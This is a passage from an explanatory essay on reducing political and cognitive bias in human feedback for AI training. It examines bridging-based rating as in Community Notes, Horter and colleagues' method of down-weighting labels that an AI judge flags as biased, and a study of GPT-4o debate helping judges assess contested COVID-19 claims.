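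The method has a more serious problem when one side is right. Suppose one group judges the tax-cut answers fairly and chooses the accurate one 62% of the time, while the other group has a pull of −2 and chooses it only 18% of the time. In log-odds, these rates are about 0.5 and −1.5. The method treats the two groups as equally biased in opposite directions, so it takes the midpoint, −0.5, and scores the wrong answer higher.

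When raters disagree, Community Notes can show no note, though this leaves some false posts uncorrected. A chatbot usually has to answer, and if its answers score highly only for uncontroversial qualities, training may favour vague answers that neither side objects to, even when the evidence clearly supports one side.

A single viewpoint scale also protects only the groups it separates. Twitter's program used one dimension because a second added little. If members of a small ethnic group lean left and right in the same proportions as everyone else, their shared objection to a note won't count as a viewpoint, and the majority can outvote them. Allen and colleagues raise a similar concern about crowds, since it is unusual for two parties to be as roughly equal as the American ones. Social media companies are nevertheless extending this kind of system, and Meta's *Community Notes* invites users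 of Facebook, Instagram and Threads to write and rate notes.

### Discounting choices that look biased

Instead of choosing better raters, a developer can give less weight to their worst choices. Horter and colleagues do this by changing the rationality parameter, which the earlier formula calls k, for each label. Before training, an AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a known reasoning error. Then

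k = σ(s × (θ − D))

where θ is the probability at which k falls to one half, and s sets how sharply it falls. With s at 10 and θ at 0.5, for example, a choice that looks sound (D = 0.2) gets a k of 0.95, and one that looks biased (D = 0.8) gets 0.05. Three biased labels would then have much less influence than one sound label.

The judge evaluates the rater's choice as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the tempting answer to a tricky question keeps her full influence. The method therefore keeps the labels that are most useful on hard questions.

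In the simulation described earlier, ordinary training almost wiped out the model's accuracy, but training on the adjusted labels raised it to 68%. Accuracy was 83% when half of the labels were wrong and 54% when five out of six were. The score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

These gains depend on how well the judge recognises each kind of error. For the 21 kinds it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing, accuracy improved by at most one point. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 examples of each error with known answers to find the kinds it tended to get backwards, then reversing its verdicts on those kinds.

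A judge that can tell which answer is wrong could also label the answers itself. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of k, so their results don't show how much the simulated human labels added to the judge's own opinion. They acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but argue that psychologists have firmly established these errors.

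That defence is weaker for politics. Psychologists agree that the ball costs 5 cents, but they don't agree on whether a Republican who doubts a story about a Republican senator is biased or just has different information. A judge with its own political leanings might discount honest choices from one side. The method has not yet been tested for this problem, since the researchers simulated the labels and left out questions about stereotypes.

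### Letting two AIs argue

Raters with strong beliefs may do better if they hear the case against their first choice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge difficult claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question them. In the other condition, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time.

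| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. The paper's summary says that it helped mainstream judges more, but this refers to debate's advantage over the single adviser, which was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The sceptics' figure could be due to chance (p = .2). The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser misled them more. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 40% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 61% of sceptics.

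Debate was less successful at correcting firm mistakes. Among people who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42% did after hearing from the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. But the single adviser also talked 27% of confident people out of right answers, compared with 13% for debate.

Some of the 7 points may come from thinking longer, because a session lasted about 11 minutes and the experiment had no group that took more time without debating. Because the results combine claims that suited each group's beliefs with claims that didn't, they show that debate made people with strong beliefs more accurate, but not that it reduced their bias.

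A single adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline to compare debate with. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead people to better judgements than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful for claims that a model often gets wrong, or where nobody knows how often it is wrong.
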